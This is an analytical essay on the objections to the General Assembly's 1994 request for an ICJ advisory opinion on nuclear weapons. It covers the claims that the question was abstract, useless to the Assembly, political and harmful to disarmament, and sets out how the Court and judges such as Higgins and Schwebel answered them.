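# Objections that the nuclear weapons advisory question was abstract, political and harmful to disarmament

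## How the question reached the Court, and when the Court may decline to answer

On 15 December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether the "threat or use of nuclear weapons" is "in any circumstance permitted under international ...". The request, resolution 49/75 K, passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. According to France's written statement to the Court, *Exposé écrit du Gouvernement de la République française* (1995), the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against it and China did not vote. These five are the nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

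Several of the states that lost the vote then asked the Court not to answer. They argued that the question was too abstract for a court, that an answer would not help the Assembly, that the subject was political, and that an opinion could upset ongoing disarmament talks. On 8 July 1996 the Court rejected these arguments and decided by thirteen votes to one to answer. Judge Shigeru Oda cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion.

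In at least seven resolutions since 1961, the Assembly had declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and be a crime against humanity. Such resolutions are formally recommendations, however, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia all denied that these had settled the law, as Egypt noted in its written comments to the Court. Indonesia introduced the request on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, after lobbying by a coalition of non-governmental organisations called the World Court Project. Indonesia had brought a similar draft to the Assembly in 1993 but then held it back.

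### Advisory opinions and lawsuits

The Court decides contentious cases and gives advisory opinions. In a contentious case, one state sues another. Both must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide, and the judgment binds them. In advisory proceedings, a UN body asks the Court for legal advice, which is not binding. There are no parties, but states may file statements and speak at the hearings to inform the Court.

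This difference mattered a good deal to the nuclear powers. A state can keep a lawsuit about its arsenal out of the Court by withholding consent, but it has no veto over a request from the Assembly. As Egypt reminded the judges, the Court had held in 1950 that no state can prevent an advisory opinion that the UN considers desirable. An unwilling state can still try to persuade the Court to refuse.

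Article 96 of the UN Charter sets out who may request an advisory opinion. Its first paragraph allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to request one on "any legal question". Its second allows other UN organs and specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), to do so if the Assembly authorises them, but only on legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". Under Article 65 of its Statute, the treaty that governs its work, the Court "may give an advisory opinion on any legal question" when an authorised body asks for one.

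The Government of the Russian Federation's *Written Statement and Comments of the Russian Federation* (1995) distinguishes two meanings of "may" in Article 65. The Court may answer only bodies that have the right to ask, and it may decline to answer even them. The Court has long agreed on the second point. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the opinion itself, describes Article 65 as "more than an enabling provision", under which the Court has discretion to decline even after it has established its power to answer.

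### Jurisdiction first, then discretion

The Court therefore works in a fixed order. It asks whether the Charter authorises the requesting body to put the question, then whether the question is a legal one, and only after that whether there are compelling reasons to refuse. A failure at either of the first two steps ends the matter. France quoted the Court's own words on this from 1962: if a question is not legal, the Court has no discretion and must refuse, and if it is legal, the Court may still refuse. (In the same statement France gave the non-legal character of the nuclear question as its first "decisive reason" for declining, which puts an argument about power under the heading of choice.)

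The first step was easy for the Assembly. Some states argued that the limit in the second paragraph of Article 96 also applied to the first, so that the Assembly too could ask only about matters within its activities. The International Court of Justice did not rule on this argument, because the request met that limit anyway. Under Articles 10, 11 and 13 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, consider the principles governing disarmament, and encourage the development of international law. It had debated nuclear weapons every year in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and had held special sessions on disarmament in 1978, 1982 and 1988. The Assembly could only make recommendations on the subject, but the right to ask for advice does not depend on the power to issue binding decisions.

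At the second step, the Court relied on its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, where it had held that a question framed in legal terms and raising problems of international law can by its nature be answered on the basis of law. Here, the Court would have to find the existing rules, interpret them and apply them to the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges considered this an essentially judicial task, regardless of the question's political aspects.

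The test for the third step grew out of two older opinions. In its 1950 opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, the Court said that it takes part in the UN's work by replying to requests for opinions, and that a reply "in principle, should not be refused". It was more definite in a 1956 opinion on staff complaints against Unesco, the UN's educational and cultural agency, where it said that only "compelling reasons" could lead it to refuse. The Court repeated that phrase in opinions of 1962, 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1989.

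By July 1996 the present Court, which dates from 1946, had never used its discretion to refuse a request. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, declined once, in the Eastern Carelia case of 1923. The question in that case directly concerned an ongoing dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia. Russia did not belong to the League of Nations, had not joined the Permanent Court's Statute, objected to the proceedings and refused to take part.

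That precedent was of little use to the objecting states in 1995. All of them were UN members, and so parties to the Statute, and all of them took part in the proceedings. The Permanent Court had also declined to answer partly because the question concerned a real dispute, whereas one of the main objections in 1995 was that there was no dispute behind the question. The objecting states were asking the Court to decline to answer, which it had never done, and they had little guidance on how strong a case they needed. In its 1996 opinion, the Court did not define a compelling reason and found only that a series of arguments did not amount to one.

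### The World Health Organization's earlier request

The General Assembly's question was the second about nuclear weapons to reach the Court. On 14 May 1993 the WHO's assembly had voted, by 73 to 40 with 10 abstentions, to ask whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution.

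The WHO's request faced an objection under the second paragraph of Article 96. The Government of the United States (1994) argued in a written statement that the WHO exists to help states provide health services, and that nothing in its constitution gives it authority over the legality of weapons. It also argued that harm to health could not be enough to bring a subject within the WHO's competence, because few state actions would then fall outside it. The WHO's own Legal Counsel had taken a similar view in 1993, advising member states that the lawfulness of nuclear weapons was not within the organisation's normal competence. Russia added that any answer would encourage international organisations to act beyond their legal powers.

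On 8 July 1996, the same day that it answered the Assembly, the Court refused the WHO's request for lack of jurisdiction. It therefore did not consider whether there were compelling reasons to decline, and it had still never declined a request as a matter of discretion.

The WHO's lawyer had also said, in another passage the United States quoted, that nuclear weapons fell squarely within the mandate of the UN and that the General Assembly could put the question of illegality to the Court if it wished. When the Assembly did so, the United States objected again. The two positions are consistent, because a body can have the right to ask a question that the Court would do better not to answer. But both American statements contain, almost word for word, the same sentence calling the question "vague and abstract" and referring to other UN bodies with "an express mandate" to deal with the subject.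 That sentence fits the Assembly's request less well, because the Assembly itself has a mandate on disarmament.

### Who took part, and who objected

The Assembly had asked for an answer "urgently", and the Court gave one nearly nineteen months later. The Court allowed states until 20 June 1995 to file written statements and until 20 September to comment on one another's. Twenty-eight states filed statements, including four of the five nuclear powers and some of the smallest UN members. China, the fifth nuclear power, filed nothing and did not appear at the hearings. Egypt, Nauru and Solomon Islands sent comments, though Nauru later withdrew its own. The hearings ran from 30 October to 15 November 1995 and covered both requests. Twenty-two states spoke, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appeared with the Japanese delegation.

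Egypt, which wanted the Court to answer, grouped the objections into four categories in its comments and noted which governments had made them. The table below follows Egypt's notes, except for the rows on France and Russia, which are based on those states' own statements. In the other rows, a dash means that Egypt did not attribute that argument to the state.

| State | Too abstract | No use to the Assembly | Political | Harmful to disarmament efforts |
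|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | – | Yes, to the NPT |
| Finland | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Russia | Wording too broad, but no request to decline | – | – | – |

France also argued that, because states had deliberately avoided the legality of nuclear weapons in their negotiations, a ruling on it would turn the Court into a legislator. Germany similarly warned that the Court would have to overstep its judicial function. The Court replied that it states existing law and does not legislate, and that the objection assumed that no relevant rules existed, which was the point in question.

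Of the four nuclear powers that voted against the Assembly's request, only Russia did not ask the Court to leave the question unanswered. Egypt listed Russia among the states that found the question too abstract, but at the hearing on 10 November 1995, recorded in the International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (1995), the Russian representative A. G. Khodakov asked the judges to refuse only the WHO's request. He criticised the wording of the Assembly's question because it asked whether the law permits nuclear weapons, when in his view states are free to do whatever the law does not prohibit, and because it did not distinguish between aggression and self-defence. He then argued that no general ban existed.

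At least one more state probably objected. The British minister David Davis told Parliament in December 1995 that eight European Union governments had filed statements on the two requests and that six had argued against answering (Hansard, 1995). He named none of them, but five would be the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland. The sixth is most likely Italy, a NATO member that also disputed the legal weight of the Assembly's resolutions. However, Davis's count covers both requests, so the sixth government may have objected only to the WHO's.

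Other states had raised objections earlier, in New York. According to France, Australia told the First Committee in November 1994 that the question was not suitable for judicial examination. Australia opened the hearings a year later, with its Solicitor-General, Gavan Griffith, and its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, as counsel. Morocco and Benin also spoke against the request in the committee, although both belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, on whose behalf Indonesia had brought it. Neither took part in the proceedings in The Hague.

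### The outcome in brief

The Court had cautioned that it might agree to answer the question without being able to answer it completely, and its reply was indeed incomplete. The judges found no rule that specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban on them either. They split seven to seven on the central finding, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. All fourteen judges agreed that there is an obligation to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

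## The objection that the question was abstract and hypothetical

All six governments known to have asked the Court not to answer the General Assembly complained that the question was too abstract. They used the words "vague", "abstract" and "hypothetical" more or less interchangeably, although at least three different claims lay behind them:

- No actual dispute had given rise to the question.
- Its wording was too loose for a court to work with.
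- The legality of a nuclear strike depends on its circumstances, and nobody could know those in advance.

The claim about circumstances was by far the most serious, and the Court's reply to it was the thinnest.

### The lack of a dispute

The Government of the United States told the Court that this request, unlike earlier ones, did not present "a dispute or situation upon which specific legal advice can usefully be given". The Government of the United Kingdom (1995) likewise said in its written statement that the question had not arisen from any particular use or threat of use of nuclear weapons.

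The Government of Egypt replied that these states were confusing the Court's two functions. Judges in a lawsuit need to know the facts of the dispute because their judgment will settle it, but a UN body may need legal advice even when no state is suing another. The International Court of Justice agreed, saying in paragraph 15 of its opinion that advisory opinions are not meant, "at least directly", to settle disputes between states, so the lack of a dispute was no reason to decline to answer.

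This seems clearly right. Besides, a real disagreement lay behind the question, though it concerned the law and not any incident. The United States acknowledged later in the same statement that UN members held markedly different opinions on whether using nuclear weapons was lawful.

### The wording of the question

France relied on Article 65 of the Court's Statute, which requires a requesting body to put its question in exact terms, and argued that the Assembly had not done so. The Assembly had not specified a treaty to interpret, a rule to apply or even a branch of international law, nor had it indicated which facts might matter. France also complained that the sponsors had not defined a "threat". Every defensive army is threatening in the sense that it deters attack, and if that were unlawful, France said, the legality of all the world's armies would be in doubt.

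The English and French texts of the question also differed. In English, the Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted". The French version asked whether it is permitted "en toute circonstance", which can mean "in every circumstance". France pointed out that the answer to that question is obviously no, because no state may use any weapon in a war of aggression. France also quoted the French text of Indonesia's 1993 draft, which is much closer to the English. It had asked whether there are circumstances in which international law authorises such weapons. The English wording stayed the same from one year to the next, so the difference probably came from the translation.

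The Court declined to rule on the difference between the two texts. It said the real objective was clearly to determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is legal or illegal. It did not discuss France's argument from Article 65, which is a small gap in its reasoning, but the objecting states' conduct suggests that they understood what the Assembly wanted to find out and had little practical difficulty with the wording. France concluded that such a general question could only concern rules that bind all states, meaning customary law, and discussed those rules at length. The United States organized its legal analysis under headings that included poison weapons, neutrality, genocide, environmental treaties and human rights.

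### Circumstances that nobody could know in advance

The United Kingdom accepted that the Court may answer an abstract question, but maintained that the judges must still be able to analyse it in "some particular factual matrix". In its view, the essence of judicial work is to apply principles of law to specific situations. It quoted Manley Hudson, an American jurist and later a judge of the Permanent Court, who wrote in 1925 that the Permanent Court "is not asked to work in vacuo" (in a vacuum). The United Kingdom argued that the Assembly was now asking the Court to work in a vacuum.

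The argument went as follows. No treaty specifically prohibits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in all circumstances. The Court would therefore have to rely on more general rules, such as those on self-defence and the conduct of war. General rules produce a verdict on a weapon only when judges apply them to a particular use of it, and the Assembly had not described one. The judges would have to consider:

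- the location, scale and nature of the original attack, and whether it had already happened or was only imminent
- what the attacker seemed to want, and what other means of defence the victim had
- the type of nuclear weapon that the victim used in response
- the effects of that weapon in the area, including on non-military sites and on the environment in the long term

The United Kingdom called these factors and their permutations "endless". It concluded that the Court did not have, and could not have, enough material to consider them all.

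France made a similar argument and added that the Court would lack the facts it needed. The Court had said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that judges must know the relevant facts before they can rule on a legal question, and it takes care over facts even when the events are in the past and fairly easy to establish. Here, France argued, it would have to invent the circumstances and then judge them. The United States also warned against speculating about "unknown future situations" on a matter of such importance. It said that legality would depend on factors "that can only be guessed at", such as the characteristics of the weapon, the military need to destroy the target and the risk to civilians.

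Hudson's remark gives the objection little support. He was describing the requests the League of Nations had sent to the Permanent Court in its first few years, and the passage the United Kingdom quoted contains no rule about which requests a court may accept.

The first step of the British argument has a bigger problem. The circumstances of a strike matter only if the law contains no outright ban, and whether it contained one was part of what the Assembly had asked. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties never "under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. A judge asked whether a party to that treaty may launch a chemical attack could say no without knowing the target or the likely casualties. Egypt believed that international law already prohibited nuclear weapons in a similarly general way. The Court eventually disagreed, but only after examining the law. Accepting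 the British objection at the outset would have meant deciding part of the case in the United Kingdom's favour.

In its reply on abstractness, Egypt instead cited Judge Philadelpho Azevedo, who had written in 1948 that the Court may properly give an abstract answer that can later be applied to several actual situations. Egypt added a Latin maxim that the smallest circumstance of fact can make a great difference in law. Egypt took this as a reason to leave such facts out of the opinion, but the maxim would have fitted the British statement equally well, because the United Kingdom treated the importance of small facts as a reason not to give an opinion.

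### The 1948 precedent and the Court's answer

The Court's main authority for answering abstract questions was its first advisory opinion, *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948). In November 1947 the Assembly had asked whether a member state voting on the admission of a new UN member could make its consent depend on conditions not listed in Article 4 of the Charter. The Court rejected the suggestion that it should not deal with questions in abstract terms, calling it "a mere affirmation devoid of any justification", and said it could give an opinion on any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". In paragraph 15 of the nuclear weapons opinion, the Court quoted both phrases and cited its opinions of 1954 and 1971 in support.

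France had tried to distinguish the 1948 case in advance. In that case, the judges had to decide whether the list of conditions in a single treaty provision was complete. The International Court of Justice had described the case in much the same way in *Admission to the United Nations* (1950), where it recalled that the earlier request, though "framed in abstract terms", had invited it to interpret a treaty provision. Facts about a particular candidate could not have changed the answer. The abstract wording also concerned an actual dispute, since, as the United Kingdom noted, the admission of new members had reached an impasse.

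The nuclear question was abstract in a stronger sense than the 1948 question, because it covered the whole of international law and at least part of the answer depended on facts. The 1948 opinion shows that a question need not concern a particular event, which the United Kingdom had already conceded. It is much less useful for answering the British argument that judges cannot assess the use of a weapon without knowing how, where and why it was used.

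The Court dealt with that argument in two sentences. It did not think that it would "necessarily have to write 'scenarios'", study different types of nuclear weapon or evaluate complex and controversial technical and strategic information. It would simply apply the relevant legal rules. It did not explain how it could reach a conclusion about "any circumstance" without examining particular circumstances. In *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* (1997), the international lawyer Richard Falk found the Court's reasons for answering the question convincing, but he was discussing the general duty to respond to UN bodies and did not consider the passage on scenarios separately.

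### The same rules applied to a warship and a city

The Court's position is easier to assess with an example. Suppose that a state is acting in lawful self-defence and is considering two nuclear strikes, one with a low-yield weapon against a warship at sea and one against a city. (Without a right to use force, the state could not lawfully carry out either strike, whatever the weapon.)

Two rules of humanitarian law, the part of the law of armed conflict that protects people from the effects of war, do most of the work here. Under the rule of distinction, a state may never make civilians the object of an attack, and may never use a weapon that is incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, it may not attack even a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. (Self-defence has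 a proportionality rule of its own, which limits a state to the force it needs to repel the attack.)

The warship was one of the United Kingdom's own examples. A warship is a military target, and if it is far from land and other vessels, an attacker may be able to hit it without hitting any civilians. The strike could then comply with the rule of distinction. It could also be proportionate if the expected civilian losses were close to zero and the ship posed a serious danger. But civilian losses might become excessive if the ship were near a port, the yield were higher, or the wind carried fallout towards a populated coast, which might also belong to a neutral state. The law also forbids causing unnecessary suffering to combatants, so it matters whether a conventional torpedo would have sunk the ship.

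If an attacker aims a nuclear weapon at a city's inhabitants, the rule of distinction forbids the strike whatever the military gain, and judges can reach that conclusion without knowing the yield or the weather. If the attacker is aiming at a military headquarters in the city centre, the target is lawful and the legality of the strike depends on proportionality. The military gain would have to be extraordinary to justify a weapon that would kill a large part of the population. Judges would need to know more to assess a very small weapon used against a headquarters on the outskirts.

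A general opinion can therefore establish which rules apply, which attacks are always unlawful, and which facts determine whether the others are lawful. Without those facts, it cannot establish whether a particular strike on a ship is lawful.

The International Court of Justice decided several issues without needing scenarios of how nuclear weapons might be used. Some states argued that a nuclear attack could amount to genocide. The judges replied that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, which could be found only after considering the circumstances of each case. They held that existing environmental law does not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons but obliges states to consider environmental damage when they assess what is necessary and proportionate. They also held that if using a weapon in a particular way would violate humanitarian law, threatening to use it that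 way would too.

The objecting states also answered the question in the later parts of their statements. The United States and the United Kingdom both told the judges that there was no general ban on nuclear weapons, and that the legality of each use depended on the ordinary law of self-defence and armed conflict. Whether or not this is correct, it is a legal answer to the Assembly's question, and both governments gave it without knowing the facts of any future war.

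### The cases that the Court could not decide

Towards the end of its analysis, the Court lacked the kind of information it had said it would not need. Several states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, had argued that a limited nuclear strike could be lawful. In paragraph 94, the Court observed that none of these states had specified the circumstances that would justify a "clean" strike with a small weapon, or indicated whether limited use would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court said it therefore had no sufficient basis for deciding whether their view was valid.

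The Court could not endorse the opposite view either. In paragraph 95 it described the use of nuclear weapons as "scarcely reconcilable" with the requirements of humanitarian law, but said that it did not have enough to conclude with certainty that every use would violate them. In paragraph 97 it said that it could not decide on extreme self-defence because of the facts available to it and the state of the law. In the example above, the finding of general illegality fits the strike on the city, and the strike on the warship is among the cases the Court left undecided.

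Judge Rosalyn Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, called it inconsistent for the Court to reject the complaints about vagueness and scenarios at the start of its opinion and then plead uncertainty about the law and the facts at the end. The criticism is fair. The Court's distinction between refusing to answer and answering incompletely partly protects it, but does not justify its assurance in paragraph 15, because the Court avoided studying different weapons and strategies only by leaving open the cases that required such a study.

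It is less clear that the missing facts help the objecting states. The nuclear powers were best placed to describe a lawful nuclear strike, but they had told the Court that discussing specific cases would be speculation. They may have had good reasons for this, since a state that relies on deterrence will not want to announce exactly when it would use its weapons. Even so, they were partly responsible for the gap in the evidence. If that gap were a compelling reason to decline, a state could defeat a request by withholding information and then objecting that the Court lacked it.

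Some of the judges also thought that they had enough to answer the question. In a dissent issued with the opinion, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote that the law and the available facts "permitted the Court to answer one way or another" (International Court of Justice, 1996). He voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in international law, and Higgins voted for it, but both believed that the Court could have given a fuller answer.

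### How Schwebel and Higgins dealt with circumstances

The Court had considered it unnecessary to write scenarios, but Vice-President Stephen Schwebel (1996) wrote some in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*. At one extreme were large-scale attacks on enemy cities and industries. He did not accept that a use of nuclear weapons that could kill many millions of people indiscriminately might be lawful. At the other extreme was the use of a nuclear depth-charge, an underwater bomb, against a submarine about to fire nuclear missiles. He wrote that this "might well be lawful" because it would cause no immediate civilian casualties and would prevent vastly greater harm. A strike on an enemy army in a desert fell between the two and would be lawful in some circumstances but not in others. He concluded that lawfulness depended on the facts of the case.

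Schwebel needed only a few paragraphs to sort the clear cases from the doubtful ones, which suggests that a judge can do this without examining every one of the endless permutations Britain listed. But his submarine example relies on claims that a nuclear depth-charge would release far less radiation than the submarine's missiles, and that a conventional one might not destroy the submarine. Both claims are plausible, but he cited no evidence for either, which is roughly what the United States had warned against.

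Schwebel also discussed a real case. In January 1991, shortly before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, US Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker warned that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons, although the President had already decided against this. According to Rolf Ekeus, the UN's chief weapons investigator in Iraq, Iraqi officials admitted that they had loaded biological agents into roughly 200 missile warheads and bombs. Iraq did not use them, and Aziz told Ekeus that the perceived nuclear threat had been decisive. Schwebel concluded that the threat was lawful and had upheld the principles of the UN Charter.

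This episode undermines the claim that the question was purely hypothetical, because the judges had a recent threat to consider as well as the two nuclear attacks of 1945. Falk argued that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appeared to be unlawful under the Court's reasoning, because Japan was already close to defeat.

But the Iraqi case also shows how hard it can be to establish the facts. Schwebel's evidence came from a memoir, a television documentary, newspaper reports and testimony to the US Senate. Baker admitted that he did not really know why Iraq had held back, and Ekeus warned against simply believing Aziz's story. More importantly, Schwebel did not settle what Baker had threatened to do. Baker wrote of tactical retaliation, while Aziz reportedly understood him to mean nuclear weapons "against Baghdad, or something like that". The difference matters a great deal because the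 Court held that a state may not threaten a strike that would violate humanitarian law. Tactical retaliation might resemble the strike on the army in the desert, while Aziz's version was a strike on a city. Schwebel added that a proportionate nuclear response could have been a lawful reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that the law allows in answer to an enemy's violation. But the difficulty remains, because whether a reprisal is proportionate also depends on the target.

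Higgins invented hardly any scenarios and instead tried to make the general rules more precise. On proportionality, she wrote that a military gain could justify massive civilian casualties only if it related to the survival of a state or to sparing its population vast and severe suffering, and only if no other way of destroying the target was available. On distinction, she wrote that a weapon is unlawful in itself if a state cannot aim it at a military objective alone. She added that "nuclear weapon" covers a variety of weapons with different effects, so some types might fail this test and others pass it.

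These tests would not decide the warship case, but a government or a later court could use them to work out what to look for. Higgins thought the majority should have done this work but skipped it. In her view, the Court listed the principles of humanitarian law and then went straight to the conclusion that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful. She asked whether "generally" referred to the number of cases, to certain types of weapon or to a rule with exceptions, and found no answer in the opinion.

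Judge Higgins described what judges do much as the United Kingdom had. She wrote that it is "exactly the judicial function" to take general principles, elaborate their meaning and apply them to specific situations. But she said that this holds for advisory proceedings as well as for lawsuits, and she agreed with all of the Court's reasons for giving an opinion. The United Kingdom had argued that the Court should not answer because the law has to be applied to specific circumstances, which she saw as a reason for the Court to say more.

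Schwebel voted to answer the question, yet he wrote that the Court would have done better to decline than to end without a conclusion on extreme self-defence. He was astonished that the Court could find no answer in the law on such an important matter. His complaint differed from that of the objecting states, because a better description of the facts would not have solved the problem. Lawyers call such a result a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (2008) suggests that the Court had, perhaps unintentionally, revived an old debate about whether international law is complete.

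An incomplete answer can also do some harm, because governments may read permission into whatever the Court leaves open. President Bedjaoui tried to prevent this by insisting that the Court's inability to go further did not allow nuclear weapons to be recognised as legal. His statement is reproduced in a publication of IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organisation that helped to found the World Court Project. Higgins thought that the Court's formula did leave open the possibility that a strike in violation of humanitarian law could be lawful, which was more than the nuclear powers had claimed.

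The objecting states were right that the legality of some nuclear strikes depends on facts the Court did not have, and the Court was wrong to suggest that this would not be a problem. But it does not follow that the judges should have declined to answer. Falk counted only three judges, Schwebel, Higgins and Gilbert Guillaume, who accepted the nuclear powers' view that legality can only be assessed case by case, and all three voted to give an opinion. The objecting states treated the breadth of the question as its main defect, but it made it easier to give a partial answer. If the Assembly had asked only about low-yield strikes on warships, the answer would have depended almost entirely on the missing facts, and the objection would have been much stronger.

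## The objection that an answer would not help the General Assembly

The Court gives an advisory opinion to help the requesting UN body do its work. The objecting states therefore argued that the Court should not answer a question if the body that asked it cannot use the answer.

The United Kingdom made this argument in the most detail. It accepted that the Court takes part in the UN's work by replying to requests, but argued that its contribution should be constructive. It cited *Northern Cameroons*, a lawsuit in which Cameroon had challenged Britain's administration of a trust territory. By the time the Court ruled in 1963, the territory had joined Nigeria, and the judges declined to decide the merits because they could no longer give a judgment "capable of effective application". The United Kingdom argued that the same restraint applies to advisory proceedings. The comparison is loose,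 since nobody is bound to carry out an advisory opinion.

The United States argued more bluntly that there is "little reason for the Court to grant the request" if an opinion would give the requesting body no practical guidance. This reversed the Court's test, which requires a compelling reason to refuse a request rather than a reason to answer it. The Court's earlier practice gave the argument some support. When the Court introduced the phrase "compelling reasons" in 1956, it also explained that a refusal would endanger a system of judicial protection for international officials. The United States noted that by 1989 the Court was applying the test without identifying any such harm.

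### The British survey of earlier requests

The United Kingdom sorted the Court's earlier opinions into four groups and argued that the nuclear question belonged to none of them. The table gives one example from each group.

| Type of request | Example | Why the nuclear question did not fit, in the British view |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute in a UN body about its own constitution | 1948: may a state add its own conditions when voting on new UN members? | The Charter articles on force and self-defence regulate states, not the UN's powers or internal workings, and the Court would also have to examine the law of armed conflict |
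| Guidance on how a UN body should carry out its functions | 1949: may the UN bring a claim against a state over injuries to a UN agent? | The Assembly had no task that it was struggling to perform without an answer |
| An agreement between an international organisation and a member state | 1988: must the United States go to arbitration under the agreement on the UN's headquarters? | The UN has no agreement with any member state on the use of nuclear weapons |
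| Duties of states that follow from UN decisions | 1971: what must states do now that the UN has ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia? | The Assembly cannot create legal obligations concerning the possession or use of nuclear weapons |

The United Kingdom considered it important that every opinion in the four groups had been likely to help both the requesting body and the UN as a whole, and that the benefits had clearly outweighed the risks.

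The Government of Egypt dismissed the list as "a mere academic representation", one of many possible ones, which could not bind the Court or narrow its powers. Egypt was right on this point, since the Court did not turn away the first case in any group on the list for lack of a precedent. But Egypt's reply does not answer the claim that the earlier opinions had all been useful in a way that this one would not be.

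The United Kingdom's main example of useful advisory opinions is weak. It credited the Court's 1948 and 1950 opinions on the admission of new members with helping to break a deadlock, but the deadlock lasted until December 1955, when the Assembly admitted sixteen states at once under a political bargain. The Court had advised in 1948 that a state may not make its vote for one candidate depend on the admission of others, so its advice hardly explains how the deadlock ended. If an opinion's usefulness is this hard to establish decades later, judges are unlikely to be good at predicting it.

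Egypt also argued that, even if the list did matter, the nuclear question was a request for guidance on the Assembly's functions. The Assembly deals with peace, security and disarmament, and an answer would clarify the legal context of that work and narrow a legal controversy. This argument is plausible but very general, because the Assembly would learn something about the legal context of its work from an opinion on almost any rule of international law.

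### Western Sahara and the missing decision

The best precedent for the objecting states was the Court's 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, then a Spanish colony. The Assembly had asked about the territory's legal status when Spain colonised it in the nineteenth century, and about its ties with Morocco and Mauritania at that time. Although the question was historical, the Court found, in a passage that the United Kingdom quoted, that the Assembly had a "practical and contemporary purpose". It wanted to be better able to decide, at its thirtieth session, on a policy for decolonising the territory. The Court delivered its opinion on 16 October 1975, during that session.

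The Assembly of 1975 therefore had to make a particular decision by a particular date, whereas the Assembly of 1994 had no such decision or deadline. In the preamble to resolution 49/75 K, which the International Court of Justice reproduced in its opinion, the Assembly stated its conviction that only the complete elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against nuclear war. It also recalled the UN Secretary-General's advice, in his report *An Agenda for Peace*, that UN bodies should turn to the Court more often. The preamble does not mention any decision that the answer would help the Assembly make.

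The United Kingdom also made good use of Indonesia's conduct. When the sponsors held back their first draft in November 1993, Indonesia said they wanted to preserve the momentum of recent progress on disarmament, and mentioned the hope of an early ban on nuclear tests. The sponsors brought the draft back a year later without saying what had changed. The United Kingdom argued that disarmament had advanced further by then, so Indonesia's reasons for waiting had grown stronger.

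The objecting states were right that this request differed from the one in the 1975 Western Sahara case, but it is less clear that the difference should have led the Court to refuse. The United Kingdom quoted a second passage from Western Sahara, in which the Court described the object of the request as an opinion that the Assembly "deems of assistance to it". The word "deems" leaves the Assembly to judge whether an opinion would help. The Court found a practical purpose in 1975, but neither passage requires it to find one.

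### Whether nuclear weapons were the business of other bodies

The United Kingdom argued that the Court should consider the UN as a whole, and that the important work on nuclear weapons was happening outside the Assembly. The Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, had long focused on specific measures such as limits on testing and had not debated whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. In April 1995 the Security Council had welcomed the nuclear powers' assurances about when they would not use nuclear weapons against states without them, and in May the parties to the NPT had extended it indefinitely. The United Kingdom said the legality of nuclear weapons had not been a factor in the negotiations.

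This shows that diplomats could make progress without an opinion, but not that the Assembly had no use for one. "Primary" responsibility is also not exclusive responsibility. If the Court had judged an opinion's usefulness by the priorities of the Security Council and the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear powers could have made the question useless by refusing to discuss it there. Each of the five has a veto in the Council, and the Conference works by consensus, so any one of them could block discussion of legality in both bodies, though not in the Assembly.

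Egypt thought it paradoxical that the same governments called an opinion useless and warned that it would disrupt negotiations. The two claims are compatible, because an opinion could disrupt talks without helping anyone. But the warning still weakens the American statement that an opinion would be of no practical assistance, because the Assembly might reasonably want to know the Court's view of the law if it could change how governments negotiate.

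### The Court's reply

The Court dealt with the argument about other bodies in paragraph 12 of its opinion, while discussing jurisdiction. As evidence of the Assembly's interest in nuclear weapons, it cited the annual debates, the special sessions, the yearly meetings of the UN Disarmament Commission since 1978, and the studies the UN had commissioned on the effects of using nuclear weapons. Given this long record, the Court said, it "does not matter" that other bodies were also doing important work on nuclear disarmament.

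The Court answered the main objection in paragraph 16. Some states had complained that the Assembly had not explained exactly why it wanted an opinion. The Court replied that it was not for judges to decide whether the Assembly needed one, and that the Assembly has "the right to decide for itself on the usefulness of an opinion". Egypt had argued much the same. It pointed out that a state in a lawsuit has to prove a legal interest in the case, but a UN body asking for advice does not, and may judge for itself what will be useful for its current and future work.

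This approach is sensible because the Assembly's members know more than the judges about what they plan to debate. If a court told them they did not need legal advice on nuclear weapons, it would also be making a rather political statement.

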